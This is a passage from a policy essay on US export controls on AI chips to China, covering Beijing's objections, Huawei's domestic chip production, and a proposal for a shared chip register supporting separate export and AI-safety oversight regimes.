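The objections continued in 2026. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule.

China wants the chips, so it would make these statements whether or not the controls had changed its views on safety. But the suspicion behind them has some basis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that an early American concern with anyone misusing AI turned into a policy of slowing China in particular. The Diffusion Rule's text supports this reading. It justified delays for other countries on safety grounds but didn't require American developers to test anything, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that "safety"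 meant keeping the American lead.

Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could create a military danger, because Beijing might think it was running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. A lead large enough to allow a long slowdown might therefore be large enough to provoke an attack. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger lead always makes caution easier.

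Still, the controls have not prevented all cooperation. In November 2024, two years after the first broad chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In his November essay, Amodei praises the steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By then, Washington had been considering H200 sales to China for eight months, so the hotline does not show that cooperation would survive a complete cutoff. Both steps also required little sacrifice, since neither limited what China could train.

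Denial and arms control coexisted for decades during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting missiles in 1972 and 1987, while COCOM, the Western export-control group, restricted Soviet access to advanced computers. But each side built its own missiles, so the treaties did not require Moscow to accept limits on something that Washington was refusing to sell it. With AI, the United States withholds chips from China, and a training agreement would limit the use of those same chips. China could fairly ask why it should give up training runs that American policy already tries to prevent.

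### Chinese-made chips

Opponents of denial also argue that it pushes China to make its own chips. China began subsidizing its chip industry heavily in 2014, long before the controls, so it would have tried anyway. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had few alternatives, which subsidies could not do.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each chip can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they would match about 470,000 H100s. If Huawei met that target, a developer with all of the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days at 40% utilization. But Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted.

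Beijing has sometimes discouraged companies from buying even the chips that Washington allows. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. This weakens any plan to offer China chips in exchange for accepting safety rules, because Beijing may prefer to protect Huawei's sales.

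China's domestic chip production affects the two aims differently. For denial, a control that limits China to slower or scarcer chips for five years may be worth having even if it fails in the sixth. For risk reduction, a control that speeds up domestic production brings a temporary delay but a lasting loss of oversight. The damage depends on how much of that production the controls caused, and China's 2014 subsidies suggest that a good part of it would have happened without them.

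### Separate rules with shared chip records

The US government could instead run two sets of rules that rely on the same register of advanced chips. BIS would decide which countries get chips, and a safety agency would supervise large training runs by every developer in the United States, including American ones. The register would list each chip's owner and location, similar to the one Belfield proposes as a first step toward an international chip agreement. Test results would stay with the safety agency.

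This solves the updating problem. After two years, the safety agency could lower its threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 operations while BIS set its limits by the growth of the frontier. However, the register would have to cover fairly small sites. To know who could pass its threshold within 90 days, the safety agency would need to see every cluster of 3,600 or more H100s, and two years later, at the same rate of algorithmic progress, every cluster of 400 or more.

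The register would also have to include chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. The resulting records would help BIS find chips smuggled to China, but they would give a safety agency no information about a cluster in Texas. Extending the checks to domestic chips would serve both agencies, though it would also create another target for foreign spies.

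Separate rules could also end at different times. A safety law could keep a data center's security conditions in force for as long as the site held dangerous weights, even after its country no longer needed a chip license.

Separation works less well for foreign developers. Suppose a company in Malaysia trains a model on 60,000 H100s and refuses to test it. An American safety agency has no authority there, but BIS can withhold the next shipment of chips. Congress could let BIS do so on safety grounds only after the safety agency published a finding that the company had broken a stated rule. The restriction would end when the company complied. This would keep the threat of exclusion that O'Keefe wants and give the company a way to regain access. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had neither a published standard nor an outside finding.

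China is the hardest case because Beijing treats American agencies as one government and would not give its chip records to a register that BIS could read. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them, alongside measures to preserve American leadership. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, also wanted the September dialogue to consider slower development. Neither approach requires Washington to drop its chip controls first. A shared count of Chinese and American chips would probably need a separate register under joint control, with a rule barring both governments from using it to choose targets for export restrictions.
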